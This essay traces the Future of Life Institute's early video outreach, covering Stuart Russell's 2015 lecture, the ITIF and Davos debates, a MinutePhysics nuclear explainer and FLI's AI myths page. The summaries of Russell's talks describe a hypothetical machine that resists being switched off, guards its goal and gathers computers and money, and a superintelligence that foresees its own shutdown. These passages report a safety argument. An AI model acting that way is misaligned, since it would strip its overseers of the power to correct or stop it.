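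Other organisations did film some grantees. AAAI (2016) posted selected lectures from the main conference on VideoLectures.Net. The site has a talk by Bostrom, *What We Should Think about Regarding the Future of Machine Intelligence* (2017), with about 900 views. In June 2016 Carnegie Mellon University held two days of workshops on AI safety and control, the second with the White House science office. Mallah spoke on the first day and the grantee Manuela Veloso on the second. Carnegie Mellon's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes both days.

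FLI's profiles of its researchers, including Veloso, Moshe Vardi and Michael Webb, appear to be text only, since no footage connected with them has turned up. FLI's archive lists them as "posts" from 1 October 2016, but FLI also filed its page about the MinutePhysics video as a post, so the label doesn't rule out video. Most of what the grantees produced was writing, and by the end of 2016 they had published more than 40 academic papers.

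### Russell's lecture in Cambridge

FLI posted at least one video about itself in 2015. *Happy Birthday, FLI!* introduced a video of highlights from FLI's first year and told readers they might spot themselves in it. FLI's website dates the post to 25 May 2015, a year before the newsletter that called the YouTube channel new. FLI did not name the video's maker or host. The video was a thank-you to supporters, and FLI sent its readers to recordings by others for arguments about AI.

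A week later, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) recommended a public lecture that Russell had given on 15 May at Trinity College, Cambridge. CSER, the host, had put the recording online and was about to add it to its YouTube channel. Russell had used the same title for a talk in Puerto Rico, so his slides from that talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, are a good guide to the lecture's argument.

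Russell began by saying that AI researchers try to make machines more intelligent and believe they can, but he thought few had asked what would happen if they succeeded. In his slides, an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message.

Russell thought the danger came from machines that are very good at achieving something other than what people really want. It doesn't require hatred, consciousness or an army of robots. The self-driving car example that Tallinn had borrowed from him illustrates this. He added that, for almost any goal, a machine has a reason to stay switched on, which is the difficulty with a kill switch, and also to keep its goal unchanged and acquire more computers and money. A machine asked to calculate pi would have reasons to do all of these, even though nobody had mentioned them.

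In *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, Calum Chace reported that Russell doubted anyone could make a superintelligence safe by constraining it. Russell preferred to work on its motivations and was hopeful about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone behave and tries to work out what rewards would explain the behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and the machine learns how to behave.

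Russell also described a cooperative version, a game played by a person and a robot. The robot tries to get the best outcome for the person but starts out uncertain about what the person wants, so it has to learn by watching and interacting. Russell wanted the robot to start with a wide range of possible preferences and to be averse to risk. Such a robot should explore cautiously, because an action that looks good under its best guess might be terrible under another guess it hasn't ruled out.

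Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want. A man who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have lost on purpose. To tell which, a machine needs some idea of how people make mistakes, and Evans's grant was for work on this. Russell acknowledged in his slides that people are irrational and weak-willed, and that values differ between individuals and cultures. He had two reasons for optimism. There is a huge amount of evidence about how people behave and what others think of it, and even fairly simple machines will need to understand human values to work in people's homes. The second reason seems especially helpful, since it gives companies a reason to work on the problem long before superintelligence.

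He wanted this work to be an ordinary part of AI. He said that civil engineers don't divide into people who build bridges and people who stop them falling down, and that AI researchers shouldn't either.

### The sceptics at ITIF and Davos

The other AI debate that FLI promoted in 2015 included a real opponent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) held it in Washington on 30 June. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, joined Russell, Veloso, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. When Krakovna recommended the video, she disclosed that Russell was an FLI board member and that he and Veloso had FLI grants, but she didn't mention that one of the 37 grants had gone to a project at MIRI.

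Atkinson believed that AI would relieve poverty and cure diseases, and he wanted governments to double or triple research on it. InsideSources reported that he scolded the other panellists for suggesting to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". He feared that frightened politicians would cut funding for AI. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he also accused some of the panel of Luddism.

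Soares replied that nobody was asking researchers to stop. He said that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year were going into making machines more capable, and very little into making them serve human goals. He added that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be a very big deal. He conceded that press coverage was often sensational, and complained that he almost never appeared in an article without two pictures of the Terminator.

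This answers the charge of Luddism better than it answers the worry about funding. Soares gave no argument for the five percent, and public alarm can be a bad way to deal with even a serious risk. But the two men's views were closer than they sounded. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) confirms that Atkinson supported spending on safety. He disliked the publicity. His worry about funding now looks mistaken, since spending on AI grew enormously over the next decade while the warnings continued.

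Atkinson also argued that the danger was limited because nobody could build a robot with intentions of its own. According to IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015), Russell answered that a robot could be dangerous without them. He said a system is already a problem if it takes in more information than people, looks further ahead and has slightly different goals. He compared its makers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and said they couldn't count on switching it off, because a superintelligent system would have foreseen that. Tallinn had made a similar point at MIT using a thermostat, but Russell's version is stronger because his system, unlike a thermostat, can plan.

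Veloso's doubt was harder to answer in 2015. Computers could be very good at one task, such as chess, but she did not expect anyone to combine abilities like language and planning in a single machine. If she was right, the planner in Russell's argument would never exist. Soares could only guess that superhuman intelligence would arrive in somewhere between five and 150 years. Russell answered that people shouldn't drive towards a cliff and hope to run out of petrol first. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the machine is far off, but not to someone who is sure it is impossible. Contrary to Veloso's expectation, single AI models now handle language, planning and many other tasks.

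Arkin was more worried about his colleagues. "We are an arrogant crew", he said, and he wanted policymakers and others to help decide what researchers should build. After the debate, he suggested to FedScoop that AI researchers applying for US government science grants should have to explain the social implications of their work, but without an ethics panel judging their answers.

FLI's third borrowed recording, from the World Economic Forum in Davos, was gentler, and much of it was about business and jobs. The Forum televised and streamed the 55-minute session, *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), live on 20 January with Arirang, a South Korean broadcaster. Conn (2016) posted it a month later as *Davos 2016*, with a one-sentence introduction. According to Insurance Journal (2016), Ya-Qin Zhang of Baidu worried that people were getting less smart as they relied on machines, and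 Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon expected far fewer lawyers and doctors.

Russell said the risks were not immediate, but that research on controlling such systems had to start at once because breakthroughs are hard to predict. He said something could go from "impossible" to done in less than 24 hours, and his usual example was nuclear energy. Ernest Rutherford dismissed it as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This case shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. Moore was unconvinced that the subject was urgent. In Constellation Research's *World Economic Forum Highlights the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put existential questions about AI "up there with" runaway nanotechnology and hostile aliens, and said his colleagues cared more about saving lives now.

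### The nuclear explainers

FLI's website has three video pages from March 2016, all about nuclear weapons. *Secrets of the Dead* (2016) is an episode from an American television documentary series, about Arkhipov, the Soviet officer in Tegmark's launch speech. The second video, *The Craziest Nuclear Weapons Policy That You've Never Heard Of*, is probably by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. FLI doesn't credit a maker on its page, but the group has a page with the same title on its own website. The video is about hair-trigger alert, the policy of keeping hundreds of American missiles ready for immediate launch. If satellites and radar seem to show a Russian attack, the president has about ten minutes to decide whether it is real.

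*Why You Should Care About Nukes* makes a longer argument through a conversation in which Henry Reich of MinutePhysics raises the doubts a viewer might have and Tegmark answers them. VoiceTube, a language-learning website, has the full captions. Tegmark starts with nuclear winter, which he considers a bigger threat than the explosions or the fallout. Smoke from fires started by as few as a thousand weapons could darken the sky enough to cause a small ice age, ruin harvests everywhere and potentially kill most people on Earth. America and Russia still had about 7,000 weapons each, so either could cause this even if the other never fired back.

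Reich objects that nobody in their right mind would start such a war. Tegmark replies that it would most likely start by accident. For example, faulty computer chips once caused American alarms to report Soviet missiles. In another case, sunlight on clouds caused Russian satellites to signal an American attack, and an officer prevented retaliation by trusting his instincts over the alarm. After the Cold War, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile. Tegmark concludes that a country needs only a small number of weapons to deter an attack, and that having more endangers the country itself and everyone else.

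When Reich asks what an ordinary person can do, Tegmark suggests divestment. About 2% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were involved in making nuclear weapons. People can't stop paying the taxes that fund the weapons, but they can sell their shares in these companies to help stigmatise the arms race. The video's description linked to responsibleinvest.org, a website that would help them do so.

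The first half of this argument is more persuasive than the second. The false alarms happened, and a smaller arsenal would make an accidental war less destructive, although it wouldn't by itself prevent one. The link between selling shares and a government's decision to build fewer missiles is much weaker, and Tegmark presents it as a matter of stigma, not money. FLI could point to one success, the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council's vote to divest its $1 billion pension fund, which the mayor announced at FLI's nuclear conference on 2 April. The video had come out only four days earlier, so it probably had little to do with the vote.

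### What the figure of 1.3 million means

FLI reported that 1.3 million people watched "FLI related videos" in 2016. In the same annual report, it wrote that over 1.3 million people had viewed *Why You Should Care About Nukes* to date. If FLI rounded the total to the nearest hundred thousand, it was below 1.35 million, so all the other videos together had fewer than 50,000 viewers. If FLI rounded down, the other videos could have had nearly 100,000.

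The two figures may not cover the same period, because the count for the nuclear video probably ran into 2017. FLI also didn't explain which videos it counted as related to its work. Even so, the nuclear video very likely accounted for about nine-tenths of the audience or more. Those viewers watched it on MinutePhysics, which had its own large following, so readers can learn almost nothing from the figure about FLI's new channel except that its audience was probably small.

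### An AI explainer in text

FLI's main introduction to AI in 2016 was a web page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI counted hundreds of thousands of hits on it by the time of the annual report, probably several times the audience of every FLI-related video on AI. The page explains what AI is and why it might be dangerous, then corrects a series of myths, which FLI also published separately as *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. FLI has since revised the page, so some of the wording may be newer than 2016.

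| Myth | FLI's correction |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century | Experts disagree, and AI's founders were far too optimistic in the 1950s |
| It certainly won't arrive this century, or is physically impossible | Confident predictions of this kind have a poor record, and no law of physics rules it out |
| People who worry about it think it is only a few years away | Most think it is at least decades away, but safety research could take decades too |
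| Only Luddites worry | So do leading AI researchers |
| Supporting safety research is very controversial | A small risk is enough to justify modest spending, as with home insurance |
| The danger is that AI will become conscious | What matters is what it does, not what it feels |
| The danger is that AI will turn evil | The danger is great competence with the wrong goals |
| Machines can't have goals | A heat-seeking missile has one in the sense that matters |
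| Robots are the main worry | A misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection |
| Machines can't control people | People control tigers by being smarter, not stronger |

Several of these corrections come from Russell's slides. The page also reports that the audience at the closed conference in Puerto Rico laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the myth about Luddites. In a poll there, the median guess for human-level AI was 2045. The correction about timing is now the most outdated, because many people who worry about superhuman AI do expect it within a few years.

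FLI does not appear to have released an AI explainer video before 2017. The next entry in its video archive after March 2016 is from June 2017, and the 2016 annual report doesn't mention one, though the archive is incomplete and a minor video could be missing. MinutePhysics made *Myths and Facts About Superintelligent AI* with Tegmark, but in VoiceTube's captions Reich introduces him as "back again" to discuss the recent Asilomar conference, held in January 2017. That video had about 900,000 views by March 2019, according to Net Literacy's *Myths and Facts About Superintelligent AI* (2019), while the nuclear video had passed 1.3 million much faster.

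### The channel in 2026

Ten years later, most of the videos on FLI's channel are about AI, and most are long interviews with experts. Social Discovery's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on the year to mid-2026, gives an average length of one hour and a pace of one video every ten days. FLI published faster than that in May 2026, releasing at least ten videos, three of them on the 7th. They covered unemployment, chatbots and families, how to govern AI, and a race to build superintelligence. Nuclear war, the subject of the channel's first known uploads, now comes up only occasionally.
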